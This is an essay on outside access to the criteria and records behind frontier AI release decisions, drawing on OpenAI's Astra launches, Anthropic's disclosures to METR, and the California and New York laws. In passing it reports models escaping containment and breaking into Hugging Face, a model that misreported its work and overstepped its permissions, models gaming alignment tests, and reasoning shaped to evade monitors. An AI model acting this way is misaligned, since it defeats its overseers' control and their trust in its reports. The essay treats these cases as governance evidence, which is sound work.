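# Who outside a developer should see the criteria behind frontier AI deployment decisions

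## What a release decision rests on and who stands outside it

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. The company that trains one, its developer, decides whether its own staff may use it, which customers get it first, and whether to release it to everyone else. The developer gathers most of the evidence for these decisions and writes most of the rules for interpreting it. Outsiders also have a stake in these decisions. If a model can break into well-protected computer systems, the owners of those systems bear part of the risk even if they never become customers. Which outsiders should have a right to see the developer's reasoning, and how early, depends on what that reasoning consists of.

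### From a training run to a wide release

Developers decide whether to start, halt or restart a training run, the long computation in which a model acquires its abilities. In July 2026, two models from OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, escaped containment and broke into Hugging Face, an open-source platform for developers, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. OpenAI then paused some frontier training for two weeks, held some larger runs back for longer, and restarted a large one on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

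Internal use usually comes next, often well before any release. Staff give the model coding and research work on the company's own systems, so a model that oversteps its instructions can do harm before any customer uses it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes strengthening the company's safeguards "across all stages of the training process". For GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, OpenAI added alignment tests (tests of whether the model does what people want) that could block internal use, and a period of restricted use before more staff could use the model as a coding agent.

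The releases come next, typically to a few chosen users and then to many. These decisions are rarely a plain yes or no, because a developer can release the same model in several configurations. For example, OpenAI offers verified security workers a setting called Daybreak Blue, which has looser restrictions on cyber work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, in tests, Astra completed 2.4% of requests to write a proof-of-concept exploit (code that demonstrates an attack on a software flaw) without Daybreak Blue, and 92% with it.

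### Criteria, analyses and the decision record

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes three steps that established risk management keeps separate. An organisation first sets how much risk it will accept, then estimates how likely and how severe the harms are, and only then compares the two and decides. An outsider could therefore ask for the criteria, the analyses that apply them to one model, or the decision record, which covers who decided, on what evidence, with what conditions and over what objections.

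If the criteria are written down anywhere, they are in the developer's safety framework, its written policy on severe risks. These frameworks center on capability thresholds, each of which describes a dangerous ability and the safeguards the developer must have in place once a model has it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* calls its thresholds High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs sufficient safeguards before deployment, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

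Twelve companies published frameworks of this kind after the AI Seoul Summit of 2024, and laws in California and the European Union now refer to them. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored all twelve against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere's lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. The researchers concede that the criteria are demanding for a young field, and they scored what companies had written, which may differ from what companies do. Their more useful finding for an outsider is that most developers use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for steps as large as a pause in development. This makes it hard to predict what a company will do or to establish later whether it kept its word.

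Even a precise criterion shows outsiders only part of what a release decision rests on. Anyone who read OpenAI's definition of Critical cyber capability in July 2026 knew what would meet the threshold, but could not have learned from the definition that a model was close to it.

Developers publish their analyses mainly in transparency reports, often called system cards, which accompany a model and cover its tests, risks and limits. A transparency report can include many test results without arguing that the model's risk is acceptable. A safety case is stricter because it must make that argument in a structured way and support it with evidence. It typically rests on one or more of three claims listed by Stelling and colleagues: the model lacks the dangerous ability, the safeguards would hold even if it had the ability, or the model is unlikely to attempt harm.

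A developer can also publish results without the rule for judging them. Astra reasons in text before it answers, and OpenAI's monitors read that text for signs of misbehaviour. If a model can shape its reasoning at will, the monitors are less reliable. OpenAI therefore asked Astra to follow odd instructions about the form of its reasoning, such as alternating capital and small letters. In passages of a certain length, Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time, against 16.1% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI disclosed this frankly but did not say how much further decline in the monitors' reliability it would tolerate. It wrote only that it would not accept more "beyond a limit", and promised to share more about its approach in the coming months.

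The decision record is the least available of the three. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, oversees the framework and recommends safeguards, and the company's leadership decides. OpenAI describes the safeguards section of the Astra card as a public summary of an internal Safeguards Report. That report informed the group's recommendation and leadership's determination that the safeguards were sufficient for a public launch. The section does not reproduce the recommendation or the determination, or say whether anyone objected. OpenAI also withheld details of the underlying analysis that it considered unsuitable for publication, such as information that could help attackers.

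Stelling and colleagues found that at other companies it can be unclear who makes the final decision or holds a veto. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was 0%, and only Anthropic described a similar post in detail. Seven of the twelve companies scored 0% on involving internal auditors.

### The Astra decisions, August to September 2026

OpenAI's handling of Astra is a good case because the company published more than an ordinary launch required, and the gaps in what it published are still easy to find.

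On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. It had come to that view the night before, based on expert assessments and internal tests from the past few days. A model meets the threshold if it can do either of two things. The first is to find and build working "zero-day" exploits (attacks on flaws that the software's makers do not yet know about) of every severity in many hardened real-world critical systems, without human intervention. The second is to devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that fell short of its tightened security controls, without waiting to confirm that the model had reached the threshold.

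The public thus had the criterion and a warning, but no test scores. In the post, OpenAI also promised to work with "relevant government agencies and select AI safety organizations" to test the model, but did not name them.

On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* declared that Astra met the threshold, the first of the company's models to do so, and gave some of the evidence. Astra had a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because those flaws might have appeared in the model's training data, OpenAI built a second test from 20 more recent ones. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Amelia Glaese, a vice president of research, briefed reporters the same day, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Most important for the release, OpenAI's post also stated the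 company's belief that its safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. Fuller safety testing was to follow in the system card at launch, so for two days outsiders had only the company's conclusion and some of its reasons.

The card came out on 3 September, the day of the release. A limited set of organisations in OpenAI's Daybreak Access programme got Astra first, and paying ChatGPT users and software developers were to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Only a small group of trusted testers kept access to its strongest cyber abilities. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published the same day, condensed the card into seven points, including the unwelcome one about monitoring.

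The card also contains the best public evidence of what outside testers saw. Irregular, a security laboratory, ran Astra on 226 attack challenges. Astra solved 86, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risk, had access to versions of the model that would not refuse dangerous requests, so that it could measure ability without interference from refusals. Four private firms tried to defeat the safeguards through a special interface that gave them feedback on blocking decisions at different stages, and found no bypass that met OpenAI's severity criteria. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, studied how well people could monitor the model's reasoning. It had limited time, could not finish its tests of Astra working as an agent, and made no claim about the model's overall monitorability.

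All of these testers had some form of access to the model, but it is less clear who saw the reasoning behind the release. OpenAI writes in the safeguards section that it showed its detailed biological attack scenarios to "select trusted third parties", but does not say there whether any tester or government received the full Safeguards Report.

The cyber evidence shows how much depends on that reasoning. Irregular observed no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, but OpenAI's own experts had watched Astra break a widely used browser. Astra first succeeded after 29 hours, against a version that turned out to lack some protections, and broke the official release after 12 more hours. It also took over a hardened operating system within 12 hours. OpenAI had a sound reason to withhold the products' names, since many users may not have patched them yet. But the threshold refers to "many"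 hardened systems, and OpenAI's cyber assessment does not explain how many systems that means or which of the two conditions Astra met. OpenAI resolved the doubt cautiously in this case, but an outsider who saw only the published tests could not have confidently predicted that it would.

OpenAI also revised the card after the decision. On 9 September it expanded the account of what its alignment tests could not establish, and on 22 September it corrected Astra's scores on a health test because it had set up the test incorrectly. Neither revision affects the cyber finding, but anyone who relied on the launch-day text did so without them.

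OpenAI then decided against releasing its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October, as the Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September (Mint, *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave the reasons in an interview. Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, which gives a fuller account, reports that the model did worse than its predecessor at being honest with users about what it had and had not done, and at asking permission before going ahead with tasks. It sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe. It was better at persisting with hard tasks, and Jain described a trade-off between that persistence and staying within bounds. She said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (also quoted in Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

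For GPT-6.1 Astra, the public received the outcome, a named official and a reason, which is more of a decision record than it got for the model that OpenAI did release. None of these accounts gives a test score or the score that would have been good enough, and none names a government body or outside tester that saw the results beforehand. It is also unclear from them whether OpenAI's staff may go on using the model. It seems to me that a company holding back a product on safety grounds doesn't owe anyone proof for this one decision, though the coverage doesn't settle that. But OpenAI expects its next model to be more capable still, and unless outsiders know what threshold it used this time, they can't tell whether the threshold has changed.

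### Who might look, and how

The possible audiences want different things. The public includes users, journalists, and people who never use the model but are affected by it. Regulators need to know whether a developer followed the law. Security agencies know about threats that a developer cannot see, and in the United States the government has a role in reviewing models before release. Independent evaluators test the model or the developer's safety claims, while auditors check whether the developer followed its own framework. People who wish to comment mostly belong to the public, but they also want to be heard before the decision and to receive an answer.

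The table lists forms of access roughly from weakest to strongest, with the closest equivalent to each in the Astra case.

| Form of access | What the outsider gets | Nearest thing in the Astra case |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | The fact that a decision is coming or has happened | The warning of 7 August by OpenAI |
| Published document | Text that anyone can read, often after redaction | The system card by OpenAI |
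| Confidential filing | A document for a public authority alone | The Safeguards Report would suit; OpenAI's summary of it names no authority that received it |
| Inspection | The model, the records or the staff, at first hand | Tests by Irregular, SecureBio, four private firms and the UK institute |
| Right to question | Answers that the developer must give | The press briefing that Axios attended, though OpenAI owed reporters no answers |
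| Right to comment | A formal period before the decision, in which the decider must consider responses | None in OpenAI's published account |
| Power to stop | Authority to block a release or attach conditions | OpenAI's own leadership, in its published account |

The order is only approximate. A confidential filing reaches far fewer readers than a published document, but it can include details that would help an attacker, so its one reader may learn much more. Inspection can mean anything from a few days with a test interface to working inside the company as an embedded evaluator, with access close to an employee's. The power to stop a release is of little use to someone who cannot see the analyses.

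Bad timing can make any of these forms ineffective. OpenAI published the full card on the day the first organisations received Astra, so someone with a right to comment on the card would have had no time to do so before the release began.

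## The arguments for opening these decisions and for keeping them closed

OpenAI chose most of what outsiders saw of the Astra decisions, and when they saw it. The usual argument that outsiders should have a right to see more has four premises: that a release puts risk on people who have no part in the decision, that the developer gains from judging in its own favour, that outsiders with access can find errors and broken promises, and that access does more good than harm. The argument needs all four, and some have much better support than others.

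### The case for access

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) treats the risks of frontier models as an externality, a cost that falls on people outside a transaction, and concludes that self-regulation is unlikely to protect the public well enough. A hospital with software that Astra could break into clearly bears such a cost, but it is less obvious that this gives the hospital a right to see the deployment criteria. Chemical plants also put their neighbours at risk, and the neighbours mostly rely on regulation and the courts without seeing the plant's files. But a lawsuit helps only if the victim can trace the harm and the company can pay for it, and both are doubtful after a pandemic or an attack on a power grid. Where the neighbours don't see the files, an inspector usually does. The externality argument therefore supports giving access to someone who acts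 for the people at risk, rather than to all of them.

In *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs*, Anderljung, Smith and colleagues (2023) point to the tobacco companies, which for about fifty years concealed evidence that their products were harmful. They add that a developer may have reason not to look for problems at all. But AI developers would also lose a great deal in a disaster, and they sometimes act cautiously as a result. OpenAI restricted its own work with Astra before it had confirmed the danger, and later shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

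Even without fraud, a slight bias in close cases is enough to support the premise. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, provided an example in August 2026, when it wrote in a public report that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic put its central estimate just below two in a private version of the report and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, read the private version and calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was true, but it gave readers a firmer impression than Anthropic's own analysis supported. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models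 was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In fairness to Anthropic, METR could say this only because the company had shown it the private report.

That is also evidence for the third premise, since an outsider with access found something that readers of the public report could not. Outsiders often get much less access. After the Hugging Face break-in, three outside researchers had two days on site at OpenAI, later extended to six, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, and one of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. Long access doesn't guarantee that outsiders will find problems either, as Enron's auditors failed to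 uncover and report years of fraud.

Anderljung and colleagues use Enron themselves, to argue that scrutiny works only under certain conditions. They list six:

- access to the model and to information about how the developer built it and uses it
- a searching attitude, because a developer can game a fixed test, as Volkswagen did with cars that met emissions standards only while regulators were testing them
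- scrutiny in proportion to the risk
- independence, which means that the developer gives up some control over who the scrutineers are, what they ask, what they see and what happens to their findings
- enough time, money and computing power
- expertise, which for some biological risks only a few government bodies may have

In their account, Enron's auditors were not independent, followed formulaic standards, and answered to a committee that lacked expertise and resources. This is a reasonable reply to the objection that scrutiny fails, but it is a little too convenient, since one can blame almost any failure on a missing condition. They support it with a handful of examples from other industries. A count of how often well-placed outsiders found serious problems would be more persuasive.

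Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that what companies now say about the risk of losing control of AI is too vague for anyone to verify or disprove. She wants outside investigators to produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible. Other developers could then copy safety methods that work, scientists who gain little from faster AI could join the argument about standards, and readers could judge whether the investigators had done a good job. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) lists another benefit of publication, which is that it leaves a record to compare with later claims and practices. That record makes vague claims somewhat easier to check over time.

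The premise about cost is the hardest to assess. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's study of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks and included about fifteen interviews. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models but did not pay it. The premise would be easy to accept if staff time were the main cost.

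Delay and leaks can do far more harm. Anderljung and colleagues recommended in 2023 that frontier models get at least six months of outside scrutiny before deployment. OpenAI had planned to leave only about a month between Astra and its successor. A six-month wait would have kept Astra from everyone, including the security workers who use it for defence. But some of the review could take place during training, and haste can also do harm. Anderljung and colleagues attribute the Boeing 737 MAX crashes partly to a rushed certification. Preventing one disaster might justify a great many reviews. Nobody can observe the disasters that reviews prevent, so nobody can show that the benefits of access generally outweigh its drawbacks, though they probably do for some readers and some documents.

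### If outsiders never found an error

If a developer always judged correctly, the argument so far would give no reason for outside review, because reviewers would find nothing wrong. Many people would still object to a few company leaders deciding in private how much risk everyone else should bear.

One argument for opening these decisions is that legitimacy requires it. Someone who imposes a serious risk on others owes them reasons they can examine and a way to respond, even if the decision is right. Similarly, we would object to a court that tried people in secret even if it never convicted an innocent person. Anderljung and colleagues touch on this argument when they write that such decisions "should not be left solely in the hands of frontier LLM developers".

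One argument for keeping the criteria closed is that companies, unlike courts, routinely make consequential decisions without explaining them. They do so under laws that elected governments wrote, and voters who want more disclosure can vote for it. But voters and legislators need information to decide whether they want different laws, and most of it comes from the companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, concede that this reliance "may be disturbing", and expect it to last for the foreseeable future even under robust regulation.

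The two arguments call for different documents. People looking for errors mainly want the analyses, while people who are owed reasons want a record of the decision that gives the criteria, the decision-maker's name, and the objections that person overruled. This record is usually safer to publish than test details, but in Astra's case it was the part outsiders saw least of. A confidential reader can check for errors on the public's behalf, but only partly meets the demand for legitimacy, and only if the public has some say in choosing that reader.

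### The case against publishing everything

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains why the company does not publish everything. Anthropic wants to be publicly accountable, but some of its safety information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. It therefore gives evaluators deep access and has them share evidence and reasoned conclusions. This is a good solution to objections that apply only to publication, but several of the objections also apply to the evaluators.

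The risk of helping attackers is mainly an argument against publication. A detailed account of how a safeguard works is also a guide to getting around it, and a developer can't withdraw the account once it is public. Sharing it confidentially creates the same danger only if a reader leaks or misuses it.

Publishing test questions also makes it easier to game the tests, because a developer can train a model on them, either deliberately or because they end up in its training data. Cotra notes that it is already hard to tell whether companies' training has just taught models to game the tests of alignment. Having an outsider run unpublished tests is part of the remedy. The risk of gaming is a reason to withhold the questions but not the pass mark, since developers are meant to aim for it.

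Staff will probably put fewer doubts in a memo if they expect journalists or opposing lawyers to read it. Anthropic's August report is some evidence of this, since the private version contained doubts that the public one left out. It is only one report, but if the pattern is general, it favours showing the criteria to outsiders in confidence over publishing them, because confidential readers get a franker account.

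At OpenAI, however, enforcing secrecy has allegedly discouraged staff from speaking openly. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that the company fired three safety researchers it suspected of leaking model designs to an outside safety researcher. OpenAI says they broke its rules on sensitive information and that it did not fire them for speaking out. All three deny sharing confidential information outside the company. One of them, Tomek Korbak, says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI remains committed to outside evaluators. Korbak is not a neutral source, but if he is right, an evaluator with access to every document could still miss what staff know but are afraid to say.

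Trade secrets are mainly an argument against publication, and a weaker one against sharing the criteria with confidential readers. When METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details of the speedup are commercially sensitive and could also give others a roadmap for going faster, which would worsen the risks that worry METR. The second reason is stronger than ordinary commercial secrecy because it concerns everyone's safety, but it is very hard for an outsider to test because the relevant facts were redacted.

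METR did at least see those passages, but Anthropic tells its staff not to share model architectures even with METR, because it considers them especially likely to leak, according to Hindustan Times. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) accepts that companies sometimes need to limit disclosure to protect trade secrets, and notes that low transparency makes the models harder for researchers and policymakers to study. The public can also gain when competitors learn a company's secret, for example if the secret is a better way to monitor a model. Cotra observes that companies find it legally and socially difficult to share detailed information privately, so they learn about each other's safety work mainly from what they publish.

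Liability may be a stronger argument against disclosure to a regulator than against disclosure to the public, because a regulator can impose penalties. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, warn that a legal duty to disclose safety tests might deter some developers from testing rigorously. Ball and Ramakrishnan see the same perverse incentive in any law that applies only once a model has dangerous properties. Kolt and colleagues suggest safe harbours, which would protect companies from liability arising from their reports, and penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting. Requiring developers to run the tests would address the problem more directly.

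Whether outside scrutiny delays a release depends more on its timing than on how secret the criteria are. Publishing a report on release day causes no delay, but waiting for even one official's approval can, as can a public comment period before release.

The last objection, and perhaps the most serious one against confidential readers, is that disclosure can reassure people without informing them. The public hears that respected people looked but cannot tell how thoroughly. Mother Jones makes this complaint about the four outside assessors that OpenAI announced in November 2026, because OpenAI can limit what some of them see and choose which staff they speak to. It helps if assessors can describe what they had to leave out, because readers then know roughly how much is missing, though not what it contains. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings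 depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, quotes terms that give a related protection to Apollo Research, one of OpenAI's four assessors. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

Kolt and colleagues try to meet most of these objections by giving different information to different readers. Only governments would receive details of training runs and planned uses. Governments, other developers and independent experts would all receive information about risks, incidents and safeguards, but developers would have to contribute information to receive it. Competitors reading an incident report would learn what went wrong without learning the model's design. The report could omit the developer's name, although competitors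 might guess it from the tests. The general public would receive none of this information, so the scheme does little for legitimacy. Kolt and colleagues admit that their categories overlap. A technique for making a model behave as intended is both a safeguard and part of how the developer built the model, and they leave open who should see it.

### A rule for weighing benefits against leaks

A simple rule helps with items like that. Show an item to an audience when the expected benefit is greater than the chance of a leak times the harm it would do, plus the cost of access:

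B > p × H + C

B is the benefit, p the chance of a leak, H the harm from a leak and C the cost of access.

The chance of a leak grows quickly with the number of readers. If each reader has a 0.5% chance of leaking, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak is about 3% for six readers (1 − 0.995⁶), about 39% for a hundred, and 100% if the criteria are published.

The table applies the rule to a document whose leak would do $100 million of harm. All figures are illustrative and in millions of dollars.

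| Audience | Chance of a leak | Expected harm | Cost of access | Benefit | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six evaluators | 3% | 3 | 1 | 10 | +6 |
| A hundred researchers | 39% | 39 | 3 | 20 | −22 |
| Everyone | 100% | 100 | 0 | 30 | −70 |

On these numbers, the developer should show the document only to the six evaluators. If a leak would do only $1 million of harm, as it might for a list of criteria, publication is the best option, at +29. If a leak would do more than about $300 million of harm, even the six evaluators are too many. The developer can also reduce the potential harm by removing the most dangerous paragraph or by waiting. For example, OpenAI could wait to disclose the names of the products that Astra broke into until users have had time to install the fixes.

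A rule that multiplies the probability of harm from disclosure by its severity works badly when nobody knows how severe the harm would be. Even if the probability is tiny, a large enough guess at the severity can justify withholding a document from everyone, inside the developer as well as outside.

Leaks are not independent, so the total risk can be lower or higher than the readers' individual risks suggest. If the only danger is a 0.5% chance of a break-in to one shared computer system, a hundred readers are no riskier than six. If each reader has a 0.5% chance of leaking and the system adds a 2% chance of a break-in, the risk for six readers rises from 3% to about 5%. The 0.5% figure also can't be the same for every document, because thieves try harder to get valuable ones.

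The result also depends on who makes the estimates. A developer has an incentive to estimate the harm high and the benefit low, while an evaluator who wants access has the opposite incentive. Anderljung and colleagues point out that whoever controls access has, in effect, a veto over the scrutiny. If the developer supplies the numbers, the rule only makes that veto look more scientific. The rule also adds up benefits and harms regardless of who bears them, so it leaves out the argument from legitimacy entirely.

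### A page about a biological safeguard

Suppose a developer's files contain a page describing the kinds of request that get past the filter meant to stop its model from helping someone make a biological weapon. Who should see that page?

The risk of a pandemic is one of the strongest reasons to let someone outside the developer see the criteria, because a pandemic would harm people everywhere. A developer that finds a weak point in its safeguards shortly before a release also has a financial reason to call it minor. An outsider could check whether the developer had fixed it.

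The case against publication is just as strong. Users can protect themselves from a published software flaw by installing the fix, but only the developer can repair this filter. Most readers would therefore have no good use for the page, while a few could use it to cause terrible harm.

Nobody can put a sensible figure on the harm, but in this example the rule can partly be applied without one. Showing the page lowers the chance of the same disaster that a leak would make more likely, so the size of the disaster cancels out. The cost of access is negligible by comparison, which leaves only the two changes in probability to compare. If each reader has a 0.5% chance of leaking the page, six readers need to lower the chance of disaster by only 3% as much as a leak would raise it. For a hundred readers, the threshold is 39%. Publication would have to lower the chance of disaster by as much as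 a leak would raise it, which is hardly believable for this page.

Even 0.5% may be too low when a hostile government might want the document, so it matters under what conditions people read it. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) notes that evaluators learn little about whether safeguards work if a developer gives them only a general list. Seeing a filter's exact settings would let them run more targeted tests, but would also make a leak more harmful. As a compromise, the paper proposes letting evaluators test safeguards and view such details under monitoring, for a limited time, with no more access than they need and a record of what they did.

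Kolt and colleagues would let governments, other developers and independent experts see information about biological safeguards, including the methods for preventing people from bypassing them. For this page, that seems to give other developers too much access. A warning would help them, since their own filters may have the same weak points, but each company could add dozens of readers. A description of the type of weakness, without the requests that worked, would give them most of the benefit.

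The page has to stay private, but the public can be told that the developer knew of weak points before release, whether it fixed them, which outsiders checked, and who approved the release. Attackers already assume that filters have gaps, so they would learn very little from this. Under some current arrangements, the developer could decide whether even those facts come out. SecureBio, which tested Astra for OpenAI, also conducts narrow reviews for Anthropic and needs Anthropic's permission to publish the results, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Withholding details of biological risk is easy to defend, but refusing to let an evaluator say that a known weakness remains open would be much harder to justify. Requiring the evaluator to tell a government body would take that choice away from the company without making the page public.

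## What the public can read

Until 1 January 2026, developers in the United States largely chose what to publish about their criteria and decisions. On that date, the main provisions of California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the act in September 2025, and Anthropic supported it, according to La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. The act requires the largest developers to publish their criteria and a summary of their analyses, but very little of the decision record.

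### California's SB 53, step by step

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer also had more than $500 million in revenue, together with its affiliates, in the previous calendar year. Most publication duties apply only to large frontier developers, so a young company with a very capable model and few customers can keep its criteria private.

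A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework on its website and comply with it. The framework has to describe the company's approach to ten topics, of which these bear most directly on a release:

- how the company defines and tests the thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk
- how it applies safeguards in response to those tests
- how it reviews the tests and the safeguards when it decides whether to deploy a model
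- how it uses third parties to assess the risks and the safeguards
- what internal governance ensures that staff follow these processes

The company chooses what goes in its framework. SB 53 sets no threshold of its own, and a company doesn't have to name the person who decides or state which test result would stop a release. A framework that let the chief executive release any model after reading a summary of the tests would be alarming, but it might well comply. SB 53 does add a penalty for breaking the framework. Only the state's Attorney General can sue, for up to $1 million per violation.

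The act also defines catastrophic risk narrowly. The risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, from a single incident. The model must also give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evade the control of its developer or user, or carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime with no meaningful human oversight. An attack on a hospital in which a criminal personally directs the model seems to fall outside this definition. OpenAI published tests of that kind of misuse for Astra, but SB 53 doesn't appear to have required it to.

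The other public document is the transparency report, which developers must publish before or when they deploy a new model or a substantially modified version of an old one. Every frontier developer must give basic facts, such as the release date, the intended uses and a way to contact the company. Large frontier developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, how far outside evaluators were involved, and the other steps they took under the framework. They can put all of this in a system card.

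SB 53 defines deployment as making a model available to a third party to use, modify, copy or combine with other software, unless the main purpose is evaluation. A company must therefore publish its report by the time its first customers get the model, even if it calls the release limited, but it doesn't have to publish before giving the model to testers. OpenAI published the Astra card on the day the first organisations received the model, the latest date the law allows.

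The report also doesn't have to explain the decision. A company can list its assessments and results and say that it followed its framework, without saying why the results were good enough. SB 53 does give readers some protection by banning materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about compliance with the framework, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith.

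Large frontier developers must review their frameworks at least once a year. A company that makes a material change has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification, and it doesn't need anyone's approval. It could apparently raise a threshold on 1 June, release a model under the new threshold on 10 June, and publish the change on 30 June. The ban on misleading statements would limit how far it could hide the change before publishing it, but the act doesn't settle which version binds the company in the meantime.

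The choice to leave so much to the companies was deliberate. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes a dilemma for lawmakers, who may entrench rules that don't work if they act early and may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. SB 53 lets the companies, which have much of the expertise, design their own practices and disclose the evidence for them, while public bodies check the claims. The act is partly a way to collect evidence for later laws. On that view, the weakness of the first frameworks matters less than whether outsiders can see it.

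### Where New York differs

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendments were substantial, and Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) finds that the amended act closely tracks California's law. The amending bill, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repeats California's ten topics, transparency report contents and 30-day rule almost word for word.

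The most useful difference for readers may be that New York requires a large frontier developer to describe "in detail" how it handles the ten topics. The state's Attorney General can therefore argue that a vague framework doesn't comply. In California the required level of detail is more open, and Ziosi lists it among the choices the state faces as it puts SB 53 into practice.

The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation, as in California, but $3 million for each later one.

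New York also requires large frontier developers to file a disclosure statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. The statement covers the company's identity, major owners and contacts, but not its criteria for releasing a model. Unlike SB 53, the New York act provides for a public list of the companies that have filed, so anyone will be able to see which developers accept that the act applies to them.

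The same office may consider further publication requirements if it finds that they would help safety and transparency. It could perhaps use this power to make developers publish their reasons for a release, which neither state now requires, but it is unclear whether the power extends that far or whether the office will try. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) notes that Illinois has also passed a law on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

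### What developers may cut

California and New York have the same rules on redaction. A developer may redact a document it has to publish if that is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

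Suppose a framework contains a page on the harmful biology requests that a filter fails to catch. The company could remove the page and state that it had cut known filter weaknesses to protect public safety. Readers would then at least know that the weaknesses existed. But the company could also argue that even this notice helps attackers, and state only that it had cut a page about safeguards.

Nobody outside the company has to check which of the two was justified. Neither law requires the developer to send a regulator the uncut framework or report, and readers have no procedure for challenging a cut. Both laws require confidential filings, but those concern internal use. The Attorney General could sue over a document that failed to comply and would then presumably ask for the full text, and the five-year rule would help at that point. But the Attorney General would first need a reason to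 suspect a violation, and the best evidence of one is in the passage that was cut.

An employee could supply that reason. SB 53 forbids developers from punishing employees who work on severe risks if they report a violation to the Attorney General and have reasonable cause to believe it occurred. An employee who knew that the company had cut an embarrassing page and called it a trade secret could report this. This check depends on employees being willing to risk reporting, and the allegations about OpenAI's dismissals suggest that some may not be.

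Companies can also leave things out without redacting them. The transparency report needs to contain only summaries, so a company can omit an awkward result without marking the gap or justifying it. Without relying on redaction, Anthropic's August report on its research speed gave readers a firmer impression than the private version did. A materially misleading summary would be unlawful, but an incomplete one isn't always misleading. A report with several marked cuts may therefore be more candid than one with none.

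### What the frameworks commit companies to

SB 53 relies on the frameworks being worth reading. Of the sources here, the study by Stelling and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI checks this most thoroughly. Its method affects what its low scores mean.

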